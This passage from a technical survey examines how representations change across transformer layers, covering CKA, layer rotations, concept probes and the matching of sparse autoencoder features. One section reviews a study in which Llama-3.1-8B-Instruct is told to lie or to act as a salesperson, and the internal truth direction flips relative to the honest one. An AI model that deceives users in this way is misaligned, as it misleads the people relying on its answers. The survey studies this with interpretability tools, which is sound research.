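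Deeper models seem to have longer blocks of similar layers rather than more blocks. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from the residual stream of a shallow model to that of a deeper one, and the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. Layer 12 of a 24-layer model would thus correspond to layer 24 of a 48-layer model. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports the same correspondence between models with different designs. A linear map can undo any rotation, though, so feature directions may still rotate by different amounts in different models.

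Some engineers use the blocks to shrink models. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) uses CKA to find redundant runs of layers, and *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) uses the full grid so that it can also group layers that aren't neighbours. The second paper's claim that CKA "captures functional equivalence" is too strong, because two layers can have a CKA of 1 even when every feature's direction in one is at right angles to its direction in the other. A later block that reads fixed directions would then work on one layer and fail on the other. Testing whether one layer can replace another requires an experiment that merges, removes or swaps them.

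### When a few activations dominate the score

The main objection to CKA is that a few very large activations can determine the result. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA is similar to CCA, but weights each pair of directions by the variance they explain. They wanted this weighting because in image networks the directions with the most variance were consistent across training runs. But language models have outlier coordinates, and a few tokens, often the first in a text, can have vectors far longer than the rest.

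Suppose two layers share one direction with a standard deviation of 10, and each also has 100 directions with a standard deviation of 1 that are uncorrelated with the other layer's. The shared direction has a variance of 100, half of the total. Linear CKA is 100² / (100² + 100), or 0.99, even though the layers have only one direction in 101 in common. SVCCA does better here, with a score near 0.01. But if the shared direction has a standard deviation of 100, it accounts for 99% of the variance, so SVCCA discards everything else and returns 1.

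One token can have the same effect. For 1,000 tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over 25 dimensions, with no relation between the two layers, CKA is about 0.02. If one token instead has a vector of length 50 at both layers, at right angles to all the others, CKA rises to 0.99. An outlier like this can also create a block. If the long vector appears at layer 3 and disappears at layer 28, while the other 999 vectors never change, CKA is 1 between any two layers that have the long vector and about 0.08 between a layer that has it and one that doesn't.

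A plain cosine between two layers can be high only because their vectors share a large component that is the same for every token. CKA removes this component by centring. For example, if each vector is the sum of a common part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, two layers with the same common part and unrelated individual parts have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.99. This may be why *Beyond Adjacent Layers* found grouping by cosine unusable in SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and used CKA for these models instead.

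The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists several variants that are supposed to make CKA more robust. Unbiased CKA mainly corrects for small samples. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 vectors spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions have an ordinary CKA of about 0.80, because every token resembles itself at both layers. Unbiased CKA leaves out these self-comparisons and gives a score close to 0. It also removes the effect of a single outlier token like the one above, but it doesn't correct for a direction with large variance or for a group of outliers that point the same way, as the first tokens of many texts might.

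The RBF kernel handles outlier tokens better because it caps the similarity between any two tokens at 1. An extremely long vector therefore counts as just one token that resembles no other. But a coordinate with large variance still dominates every distance between tokens.

Before computing a score, one can also drop the outlier tokens, scale every vector to the same length, or rescale every coordinate to the same variance. Scaling to equal length is the easiest to justify, since every block already reads a normalized copy of the residual stream. This limits the influence of outlier tokens, but a direction that is large for most tokens stays large. Rescaling coordinates reduces such a direction if it lies along a coordinate axis, but it also amplifies coordinates that contain only noise and makes the score depend on the model's arbitrary basis. Even without outliers, CKA cannot detect a rotation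 between layers.

### How far each layer turns the frame

*An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth* (Bhattacharya and Kolli, 2026) applied the Procrustes fit to each pair of consecutive layers in six instruction-tuned models, on code generation and translation. The fitted rotation was nearly the same size at every depth, while the remainder varied and peaked at the last transition. Vectors typically moved farther from one layer to the next in the early and late layers than in the middle third, and within a model the distance hardly depended on the task. At the final layer, both this distance and the remainder were larger when the model was producing a language other than English.

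The peak at the end fits the longer writes that Csordás and colleagues found in the last few layers of Llama 3.1 70B. It suggests that, apart from any rotation, the last layer mostly adds or stretches content. Bhattacharya and Kolli present their results as descriptive, not causal, so they don't settle whether the remainder matters for the model's output. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence on this, though it splits each layer's update differently, into the part that a function of the token's own vector can approximate and the part it can't. The approximation pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the full update. The model's predictions changed more where the approximation was worse, with a rank correlation that often exceeded 0.7 and reached about 0.95 in larger models.

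The constant rotation is harder to interpret. A standard measure of a rotation's size is its distance from the identity, ‖R − I‖_F, whose square is 2d − 2tr(R). The trace of a random rotation is close to 0, so two unrelated frames are about √(2d) apart, which is 39 for d = 768 and 91 for d = 4096. Oskin, Bhattacharya and Kolli caution that their values may be at this chance level, which would explain why they barely change with depth.

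A fitted rotation can be accurate even when its distance from the identity is at chance level. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) fitted rotations between nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. Their distance from the identity matched √(2d), the value expected if the copies' frames were unrelated, to within 0.1%. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the activations of another, but after the fitted rotation it explained 85 to 99% of their variance.

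The same value can also mean that the data don't determine R. The fit always returns a rotation of all d dimensions, even if there are too few tokens to constrain most of them. If two layers of a 768-dimensional model agreed perfectly in 25 dimensions and the fit filled in the other 743 at random, the distance would be 38.5, almost the chance value of 39.2. To rule this out, one can fit R on some tokens and check on others whether rotating the vectors predicts the later layer better than leaving them unrotated. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) takes the first step, fitting R on training data and applying it to validation data. It does this to remove the rotation before comparing layers, assuming that rotating the space only gives the model a better view of a problem. Oskin's 29-degree turn per layer corresponds to a distance of 13.9, well below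 chance, and Oskin did compare it with leaving the directions unrotated.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) examined how layers respond to small changes in their input in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of 1,000 text samples. Rotation dominated the response in early layers, while the response in late layers was nearly symmetric, with little rotation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bhattacharya and Kolli, because a layer's response to a small change can differ considerably from the map that best fits its activations as a whole, as it did in Oskin's small models.

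## Following concept directions and probes from layer to layer

A rotation fitted to a whole layer averages over thousands of directions, so it can miss a concept whose direction changes differently from the rest. Researchers follow a single concept by estimating its direction separately at every layer and computing the cosines between the estimates.

### Seventeen concepts in 29 models

Henry did this for concepts such as negation, sarcasm, certainty and deception, in models of 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, language models wrote about 250 pairs of similar sentences, in which one sentence expressed the concept and the other didn't. The direction at each layer was the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token.

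At every layer, Henry computed a separation score, the distance between the two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. The score rises and falls with depth, and Henry cut the network into regions at the low points between peaks. A concept had 2.2 regions on average. The published entry-to-exit cosines compare a concept's directions at the two ends of one region, not at the first and last layers of the network. Their mean was 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. The cosine was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model.

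The noise floor of 0.970 is probably too strict here, because Henry measured it at the layer where the separation score peaks and the estimate is most reliable. At the start of a region the concept may be barely present. The estimate there would then be mostly noise and have a low cosine with any later direction, even if the concept's direction had not changed. Henry concedes that the right floor may be lower but doubts that it would close so large a gap. The result also depends on where regions begin and end, because longer regions had lower cosines (a correlation of −0.53). The largest single-layer change in a region hardly depended on the region's length. It averaged 0.380 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a right angle. That is a cosine of 0.62, or about 52 degrees. Henry also takes the absolute value of every cosine, which biases the results the other way, toward stability,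 because a direction that reversed completely would count as unchanged.

Henry argues that a concept's direction turns while the concept forms and then settles. The evidence for settling is weaker than the evidence for turning. To test for settling, Henry compares the direction at the end of a region with the direction one layer later. Of 1,091 regions, 493 end at the network's last layer, so the direction is compared with itself and the cosine is always 1. In the other 598, the mean cosine was 0.828, which corresponds to a further turn of about 34 degrees in one layer. Henry did not measure whether the direction persists from there to the output.

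If directions do settle, the settled direction might be the better one to use. Henry tested this by removing the component along a concept's direction, replacing h with h − (h·u)u, and measuring how much separation remained at the last layer. Removing the settled direction just after each region worked better than removing the direction at the region's peak in 341 of 493 cases. But the settled direction always comes at least as late as the peak, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. Compared with directions from other layers at about the same depth, the settled direction worked better in 263 of 493 cases, no better than chance. This control is also imperfect, because the last region always runs to the end of the network, so in 453 cases at least one comparison layer had to come from inside a region.

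An earlier version of the control seemed to confirm the advantage, but it compared removal at several layers with removal at one. In version 2 of the paper, from August 2026, Henry, the sole author, withdraws this claim and several others made in version 1 in May. Version 2 keeps the low entry-to-exit cosines and the finding that the directions matter. Counting only the 472 cases where removing the direction reduced the final separation, the average reduction was 66%, compared with 0.07% for random directions.

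### A shared turn of 29 degrees

Henry follows each concept separately, so the results don't show whether concepts rotate together. Oskin tested this in August 2026 on 12-layer models that differed only in their random seed, five of which trained successfully. For each pair of neighbouring layers, Oskin fitted one rotation to about 250,000 residual-stream vectors from ordinary text, without using the concept directions. This rotation predicted the concept directions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that the directions didn't change. A rotation fitted on some texts kept 98 to 99% of this agreement on others.

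These values are consistent with the reported turn of 29 degrees per layer. If a unit vector turns by 29 degrees, the squared error from assuming it stayed still is 2(1 − cos 29°), or 0.25, which would give an R² of 0.75. By the same formula, an R² of 0.93 leaves each direction about 15 degrees from its predicted position. The shared rotation would account for about half of the angle, and the rest would be movement specific to each concept or error in the estimates. Oskin doesn't list the concepts, so it is hard to judge how well the result would apply to Henry's concepts.

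The shared rotation seems to contradict Oskin's finding, described earlier, that the model adds its answer rather than rotating existing content. In Oskin's study, the best rotation captured only 38% of the change in the residual stream. In layers 1 to 6 it captured 33%, and 81% of the resulting state was new content. Oskin also fitted separate rotations for 44 types of token, found none that mostly rotated, and concludes that the network does not perform rotation.

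The two results are compatible because a concept direction is a difference between two group averages, while the fit is to whole token states. Content that a layer adds equally to both groups cancels in the subtraction, and content that varies from token to token independently of the concept averages out. In the fit, all of this content counts as change. Suppose a concept contributes one unit to the stream, and a layer turns that unit by 29 degrees while adding three units of unrelated content at every token. The concept direction turns by 29 degrees, but most of each token's vector is new. The results also cover different numbers of layers, since 0.93 is for a single step between layers and 0.38 is for the span from layer 8 to layer 11.

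### How far the turns add up

When a direction turns 29 degrees per layer, its drift over several layers depends on whether the turns lie in the same plane. The angles add if they all do. If each turn's plane is unrelated to the earlier ones, the cosines multiply, because each turn keeps 0.875 of the vector's length along its old direction and the remaining component points in a new one.

| Layers passed | Cosine, unrelated planes | Cosine, same plane |
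|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.45 | −0.99 |
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

If the turns all lie in one plane, a direction is nearly at a right angle to its starting position after three layers and nearly reversed after six. Henry's absolute cosine, which ignores sign, would then be 0.99 and show almost no drift. Turns in successive layers could also partly undo one another, leaving less drift than either column suggests. Oskin reports the turn per layer but not the total, so the actual path in these models is unknown.

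Henry's data don't settle it either. Three of the 29 models have 12 layers, like Oskin's, and their mean entry-to-exit cosines were 0.10 for GPT-2, 0.27 for OPT-125m and 0.42 for Pythia-160m. If the turns at each layer were in unrelated planes, reaching a cosine of 0.42 would take six or seven layers, which is possible, but reaching 0.10 would take about 17, more than GPT-2 has. So either GPT-2's concepts turn faster than those in Oskin's models, or they turn in related planes, or the estimates of their directions are noisy at the start of their regions. Oskin cites Henry as finding rotation between where concepts enter and leave the network, but Henry's cosines compare the start and end of a single region, and a concept with several regions may drift further over the whole network.

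### True and false under an instruction to lie

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, use "rotation" for a different comparison. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and instructed it either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they computed the direction from false to true statements under each instruction and took the cosine between the two directions. In early layers the directions were almost parallel. From about layer 9 the angle between them grew, passing 90 degrees, until they were nearly opposite.

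The pattern held across a wide range of instructions to lie and when the model was told to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. It extended beyond truth to the left-right direction, which diverged in the same way from the one in the control condition when a question asked where an object was from another person's point of view. Yang and colleagues also found the pattern when they asked the model to play roles such as a salesperson on commission, without telling it to lie.

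These cosines all compare two conditions at the same layer, so they don't measure how far either direction moved from its position at an earlier layer. The two directions could be nearly opposite at layer 25 even if the representation of truth hasn't drifted. Suppose the model represents whether a statement is true along a unit vector t, and later layers represent the answer it is about to give along a unit vector a, at right angles to t. An honest model answers "true" to true statements, so the difference between its activations on true and false statements is t + ka, where k is the strength of the answer. A lying model gives the opposite answers, so the difference is t − ka. The cosine between these differences is (1 − k²)/(1 + k²), which is 1 before the answer appears, 0 when k = 1, and −0.8 when k = 3. The directions seem to rotate apart even though t hasn't moved, and a probe along t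 would work equally well in both conditions.

This account would also fit the point-of-view task, where the correct answer switches between left and right. It fits less well with the errors the model made because it didn't know the answer. Those errors should reverse the answer too, but true and false statements separated only weakly, and the late-layer activations formed curves, which a single direction describes poorly. Comparing the honest directions at layers 9 and 25 would test drift more directly.

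Yang and colleagues also looked for a causal link. They copied the average outputs of selected attention heads from the lying runs into the honest ones. Patching a handful of heads in the middle layers moved the answers most of the way towards lying, and as they patched more, the answers changed more and the rotation grew. They say this doesn't establish that the rotation causes the behaviour, and suggest that both have a common cause. One would also expect this pattern if the heads helped produce the answer.

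### Using one layer's probe at another

Training a new probe at each layer shows where a property is readable, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether its direction has changed. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a case where the direction changed over training. Probes trained before and after reinforcement learning both separated reasoning questions from factual ones perfectly, although the cosine between their directions averaged only 0.445. Testing whether a readout persists across layers requires training a probe at one layer and applying it unchanged at others.

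A probe can pass this test even if the concept's direction has drifted a lot. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than one without it; guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the two groups are four standard deviations apart along the concept's direction, and the spread within each group is the same in every direction. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.998. If the concept's direction turns by 60 degrees, the gap along the old probe falls to two standard deviations, but the AUROC is still 0.92. If it instead makes six of Oskin's turns in unrelated planes, the AUROC would be 0.90.

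Accuracy falls faster, because it also depends on the probe's threshold. In the example of the 60-degree turn, if the average score of the texts without the property stays the same, a threshold set halfway across the old gap now lies at the average score of the texts with the property. The probe therefore misses half of those texts, and its accuracy drops from 98% to 74%. Resetting the threshold would raise it to 84%. If a test reports only accuracy, a drop caused by an outdated threshold can look like the loss of the feature.

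The late-layer preference probes described earlier worked on one another's layers despite pointing in quite different directions. This is evidence that the readout persists across those layers, but it provides little evidence about whether the direction persists.

Testing every layer's probe on every other layer can also help separate rotation from copying, because copying makes probes transfer better one way than the other. In the example where layer 5 wrote u and layer 12 added 2v, suppose the standard deviation is 0.25 in every direction, so that u alone separates the groups by four standard deviations. The early probe has an AUROC of 0.998 at both layers, but the late probe, which points along u + 2v, has an AUROC of only 0.90 at the early layer. If the concept's vector had instead rotated by the same 63 degrees without getting longer, each probe would have an AUROC of 0.90 at the other's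 layer.

In the preference study, probes trained on early layers transferred poorly to late layers. One-way copying alone doesn't predict this. Later layers may have cancelled or rotated what the early layers wrote, or added unrelated variation along the same direction. The early probes may also have relied on something other than preference, such as wording that correlated with it.

### When the probe turns and the concept doesn't

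The best linear probe for a concept, Σ⁻¹Δμ, depends on both the difference Δμ between the group means and the covariance Σ within the groups. For example, if two coordinates each have a variance of 1, are uncorrelated, and have a mean difference of (1, 0), the best probe also points along (1, 0). If their correlation is 0.8 instead, the best probe points along (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away, even though the mean difference is the same.

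The new weights raise the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88, while the old probe stays at 0.76. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept, but it now predicts most of the noise in the first, so subtracting 0.8 times its value makes the score less noisy. If the second coordinate had half the spread of the first, the same correlation would turn the best probe by 58 degrees.

Copying between layers can produce such correlations. Suppose the coordinates are again uncorrelated, and a layer adds 0.8 times the first coordinate to the second for every token. For a concept that started on the first coordinate, the mean difference turns 39 degrees to (1, 0.8), but the best probe stays at (1, 0). For a concept that started on the second coordinate, the mean difference stays at (0, 1), but the best probe becomes (−0.8, 1) because it must subtract the amount the layer added.

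More generally, if a layer maps the stream h to Mh, the mean difference Δμ becomes MΔμ and the best probe w becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw. If M is a rotation, (M⁻¹)ᵀ = M, so both directions turn together. If the layer copies or stretches, the two maps usually differ. Estimating both directions at each layer therefore gives some indication of what the layer did, and the cosine between layers for only one of them can be misleading.

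Probes from different layers can also differ because of estimation noise. Henry compared methods on 102 combinations of concept and model, training each on 400 examples with 2,048 or more dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, many different weight vectors can separate the training texts perfectly, and which one a probe learns depends on the sample and the fitting method. Two such probes could have a low cosine similarity even at the same layer, so a low cosine similarity between probes from different layers is weak evidence of drift until someone has measured how much probes vary within a layer.

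The mean difference is simpler to estimate than a fitted probe but is sometimes a poor readout. In Henry's comparison, its AUROC averaged 0.965, against 0.998 for the fitted probe. Most of that gap came from 22 difficult cases, where the fitted probe was better by 0.119 on average. For example, the mean difference did badly on causation and authorization, although the fitted probe still detected both.

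## Matching features between dictionaries trained on different layers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make it possible to follow thousands of unnamed features across layers, but each SAE numbers its latents arbitrarily. Latent 709 in the layer 19 SAE has no special relation to latent 709 in the layer 20 SAE. To test whether a feature kept its direction, researchers must first find which latent, if any, represents it at the later layer.

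Researchers match latents either by when they fire or by the directions of their weight vectors. Matching by activity works however much a feature's direction changes between layers, because two latents can fire on the same tokens while pointing in unrelated directions. Matching by direction works only if the change is small, since a feature whose direction changed a lot would seem to have disappeared.

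### Latents that fire together

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) matched latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small by correlating their activations over 10 million tokens. They used an SAE with 24,576 latents at each of the model's 12 layers. They counted a latent as passed through if some latent at the next layer correlated with it at 0.95 or more. By this rule, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and 80% did in the later layers. Some lasted much longer, such as a latent for panic that had a close counterpart at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 between neighbours.

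A latent that counts as new under this rule may still combine latents from an earlier layer. For example, a layer-2 latent for Estonia fired almost only when two layer-1 latents also fired, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the latents that disappeared were still present in the next layer's SAE error, the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They saw no evidence of this and suggest that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged. But the component that a missing latent represented must still be in the next layer's vector unless the layer cancelled it. If it isn't in the error, the SAE may be reconstructing it from other latents, in which case the component is still there but no longer has a matching latent.

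### An assignment with three latents

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which compares weights and needs no text. It assumes that two layers hold much the same features in a different order, and looks for the renumbering that brings the weights of the two SAEs closest together. Suppose layers A and B have three latents each, and their decoder vectors have these cosines:

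| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total squared distance is the one with the largest sum of cosines. The best of the six possible assignments matches A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, for a sum of 2.22. A2 is closer to B2 than to B3, but B2 is already matched with A1. If layer B has merged A1 and A2 into one latent, a one-to-one assignment can't show this, because it must match A2 with a different latent.

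Matching each latent to its nearest counterpart would pair both A1 and A2 with B2. All three latents would then have a match with a cosine above 0.7, compared with two under the one-to-one rule, so the same table gives a persistence of 100% or 67% depending on the matching rule.

With about 16,000 latents per layer, there are too many possible assignments to check each one, but standard algorithms for the linear assignment problem can still find the best one.

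### Folding the thresholds

SAE Match was designed for SAEs with the JumpReLU activation function, which keeps a latent at zero until its input exceeds a learned threshold θ. Before matching, it folds each threshold into the weights by dividing the latent's encoder vector and bias by θ, multiplying its decoder vector by θ, and setting the threshold to 1. With θ = 4, an input of 10 originally added 10 times the decoder vector to the SAE's output. After folding, the input is 2.5 and the decoder vector is four times as long, so the latent's contribution is the same.

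The average threshold grows with depth along with the norm of the residual stream, and Balagansky and colleagues argue that folding lets the match take this growth into account. For decoder vectors, however, growth shared by a whole layer can't change the assignment. The squared distance between two folded unit vectors is

θ_A² + θ_B² − 2θ_Aθ_B cos(a, b)

The squared terms have the same total under every renumbering, so the algorithm maximizes the sum of θ_Aθ_B cos(a, b). Doubling every threshold at one layer doubles this sum for every assignment, so the best assignment stays the same. Only threshold differences within a layer can change the matching, because latents with high thresholds get priority. If A2 had a threshold of 4 and the other five latents had a threshold of 1, the best assignment would match A2 with B2 and leave A1 with B3, at a cosine of 0.10.

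In tests, folding nevertheless increased the number of matched pairs with similar meanings. It may have helped because the matching used encoder vectors, decoder vectors and biases together, and folding reduced the encoder's share of the total distance while increasing the decoder's. Between layers 19 and 20, matching on decoder vectors alone worked about as well as matching on all the weights, while matching on encoder vectors alone did badly. An encoder vector resembles a probe, so it can change direction between layers even when the direction that carries the feature stays the same.

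### How well the matches hold up

The main tests used Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and a public set of SAEs with written descriptions of their latents. GPT-4o mini compared the descriptions of matched latents and labelled each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Pairs at a small distance tended to have similar descriptions. From layer 19 to layer 20, for instance, a latent for sports players' statistics matched another for players' statistics. At larger distances, a latent for organizations and research institutions was matched with one for installation processes, because the one-to-one rule requires a match for every latent.

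Matching worked worst in the early layers, where almost no pairs received the label "same" until after layer 10. The share of pairs in which both latents fired was also lower there, though well above zero. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to uneven sparsity across layers. In the SAEs they used, the average number of active latents per token was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. Matching only renumbers latents, so it can't correct for a change in how many are active. SAEs with more even sparsity predicted the next layer's vector better. But the average stayed between 68 and 77 from layer 5 to layer 10, about as steady as in the later layers where matching worked, so uneven sparsity can't be the whole explanation.

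The descriptions may be part of the problem. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that latents in early layers respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. In GPT-2, even latents that fire almost identically can have quite different descriptions. Balcells and colleagues list a pair with a correlation of 0.976, where one description is about people's names in general and the other is about the name "Don".

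To measure how long features last, Balagansky and colleagues matched features at layers 10, 12 and 20 with those at every later layer. The judged similarity fell gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. They also chained matches between neighbouring layers, linking a feature to its match in the next layer, then to that feature's match in the layer after. These chains worked over short distances and then became less accurate than direct matches. Errors accumulate in a chain. If each link were correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of five-link chains would be free of errors. But if feature directions changed quickly, direct matches should fail sooner than chains, which only need the direction to be similar from one layer to the next. The success of direct matching is therefore some evidence that directions drift slowly in the later part of Gemma 2.

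In another test, they skipped a layer and estimated its output. They encoded the vector before the layer with the SAE trained at that point, renumbered the active latents to match the next SAE, and decoded them with that next SAE. From layer 10 on, this hardly hurt the model's predictions, but decoding with the original SAE, without matching, did at least as well. Switching to the next layer's decoder should have helped if the feature directions had changed noticeably, so either they barely changed over one layer or errors in the matching cancelled the benefit.

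### Tracing a latent back to its source

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule. They took each latent in the residual stream after a layer and found its highest decoder cosine with any latent in three other SAEs, trained on the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the feed-forward output. The cosines suggest where the latent came from:

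| Best cosine with the earlier residual stream | Best cosine with a block's output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Transformed by the block |
| Low | High | Newly made by the block |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

What counts as high or low depends on the layer.

In the copying example, where a later block adds 2v to an earlier write u, the resulting latent would have a cosine of 0.45 with the earlier latent and 0.89 with the block's output. Laptev and colleagues found a similar case in Gemma 2 2B, where a layer-17 latent for gauge bosons had a cosine of 0.48 with a layer-16 latent for particle physics experiments and 0.79 with a feed-forward latent for gauge theories. They think the feed-forward block added new information to an existing feature. If the two sources are at right angles, the block contributed about 1.6 times as much as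 the earlier latent, and together they account for 85% of the new latent's squared length. The direction turned by 61 degrees in one layer, which could happen without erasing the old component.

Repeating the search layer by layer gives a flow graph of a feature's predecessors in earlier layers. But some latent always has the highest cosine, even when all the cosines are low, so the search never stops on its own. One particle physics graph goes back to a layer-0 latent described as neglect or care in family relationships. In some of their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut the graph where the cosine with the earlier residual stream fell below 0.5. That rule would also cut the link to the gauge boson latent.

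To estimate how common each origin is, they checked which of a latent's best matches were active on the same token in web text, short stories, mathematics and Python code. Latents with no active source formed the largest group overall. Origins were most uncertain in layers 0 to 5 and fairly stable in layers 6 to 15. The share of carried-over latents rose from layer 16 onward. New latents from the feed-forward block reached a small peak at layer 18, and after that layer most latents were carried over.

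These shares depend partly on which SAEs were used. Attention was rarely a source in Gemma, for which the researchers trained their own attention SAEs, but it was the most prominent source in Llama 3.1 8B, for which they used public ones. They suspect their own attention SAEs were not good enough. The same latent can also have different sources on different tokens.

The trend with depth is the opposite of the one in GPT-2 small, where turnover was highest in the later layers. The studies used different models and different matching rules, and either could explain the discrepancy. Balcells and colleagues also tried decoder cosines but dropped them after unpromising early results. They mention that the organisation of the residual stream might change over several layers, which would be a form of drift.

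For layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues found that matching latents by highest cosine similarity predicted the later layer's vector better than one-to-one assignment did. Folding made almost no difference to which latents the assignment paired, except when the encoder biases were included.

They also tested whether the matched source latents caused the target latents to fire. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they subtracted a source latent's contribution and checked whether the target still fired. Removing the closest match switched off the target much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. For latents carried over from the residual stream, part of this effect follows from the architecture. Subtracting a vector before the layer also removes it after the layer, so a target that reads nearly the same direction must respond less. The result supports survival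 and readout but doesn't show that any block used the feature. In many cases the target stopped firing only after they removed all its known sources, and sometimes it kept firing even then, so matching by cosine similarity doesn't find every cause.

### Running one layer's SAE on another

Matching is unnecessary if an SAE trained on one layer also works on another, since the same latents then serve both. In *Group-SAE* (2024), Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues propose training one SAE on several neighbouring layers, and they cite earlier work by some of the same researchers on this kind of transfer. An SAE's reconstruction gets worse with distance from its own layer, and the loss correlates with the angle between the layers' activations. They treat the last layer of their models separately because its error followed a distinct pattern, which they attribute to its closeness to the unembedding.

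Drift in feature directions would produce such a decline. If a feature's direction turns by an angle φ, the old latent detects only cos φ of the feature and reconstructs that amount along the old direction. This leaves sin²φ of the feature's squared length unexplained, unless other latents compensate. At Oskin's 29 degrees per layer, the unexplained share would be 24% after one layer. If the turns were in unrelated planes, it would reach 55% after three layers and 80% after six.

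But new content also raises the error, because the old dictionary has no latents for it. A change of scale can raise the error too. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 4 and background activity usually gives it an input of 2.5. If the residual stream vector doubles in length and nothing else changes, the input becomes 5 and the latent fires when it shouldn't. Rescaling the activations before the test would remove this source of error. The angle between whole activations doesn't isolate drift either, because it also depends on the new content that the layers add.

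A transferred SAE can also serve as a starting point for training. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues report in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning an SAE from a nearby layer converges much faster than usual and often gives better results. *Group-SAE* adds that transfer works towards both later and earlier layers. This suggests that neighbouring layers share much of their structure, but fine-tuning can change every weight, so these results don't show that the directions stayed the same. One could measure how far each decoder vector moved during fine-tuning. This would largely avoid the numbering problem, because latent 709 would start from the earlier layer's latent 709.

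### A model in which almost nothing matches

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports far less persistence in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Its tokens are genes, ordered by how active they are in the cell. Kendiukhov trained an SAE with 4,608 latents on each of the model's 18 layers and counted two latents as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.7. Only 2 to 3% of latents had a match at the adjacent layer. Of the latents at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, 67 at layer 4, 10 at layer 8 and none from layer 12 on. By this measure, 98.2% of the layer 0 latents lasted three layers or fewer, and the rest lasted four to ten. Only 3.7% of the longer-lasting latents corresponded to known biology, compared with 59.6% of the short-lived ones. Kendiukhov concludes that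 the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer.

The matching rule explains some of the difference from Gemma. SAE Match pairs every latent with another and then evaluates the pairs, whereas a fixed threshold rejects any feature that has turned by more than about 46 degrees. The gauge boson latent in Gemma would count as new under a fixed threshold. If a layer-0 feature turned at Oskin's rate, in an unrelated plane at each layer, it would match at layers 1 and 2 but fail at layer 3, where its cosine with its starting direction is 0.67. Kendiukhov would then count it among the 98.2%. At this rate, nearly every latent should still match at layer 1, so the rate can't explain the low count there.

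The quality of the dictionaries could explain it. Kendiukhov trained each SAE on five passes over a million token positions, while Ghilardi and colleagues trained each SAE in *Group-SAE* on a billion tokens, 200 times as many samples. If two SAEs each learned a decoder vector with a cosine of 0.83 to a feature's true direction, and their errors were independent, the two vectors would have a cosine of about 0.69 with each other. They would miss the threshold even if the feature's direction were the same in both layers. Kendiukhov also trained a second SAE on each of four layers, using cells from more tissues, but doesn't report how many of its decoder vectors match those of the first. That count would give some idea of how many latents match between SAEs trained on the same layer.

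Comparing when latents fire gives very different results from comparing their directions. Kendiukhov measured how often latents five or six layers apart fired on the same tokens, and between 97.4% and 99.8% of latents had at least one partner that fired with them more than eight times as often as chance would predict. This threshold is low, because an average latent is active on 0.7% of tokens and so passes if it fires on about 6% of the tokens where the other latent fires. Each latent also has 4,608 candidate partners. The best partners averaged about 100 times chance, although this measure favours rare latents. A partner may also represent a related property rather than the same one. In one strongly linked pair, the earlier latent concerned regulation of the protein complex mTORC1, and the later one concerned autophagy, a process that mTORC1 controls.

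The model and the data could also contribute to the low match rate. The activations came from 2,000 cells of a single laboratory cell line, a much narrower sample than the web text behind most language-model SAEs, and a model of gene activity may change its representations more from layer to layer than a language model does. The atlas can't distinguish between these explanations, so the 2 to 3% figure is better evidence of how rarely features match between these dictionaries than of how much Geneformer's features change across layers. A more direct test would be to run the layer-0 SAE on rescaled activations from layer 1. If it reconstructed them nearly as well as the layer-1 SAE does, most of the missing matches would be due to the dictionaries.

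## Training one dictionary on several layers

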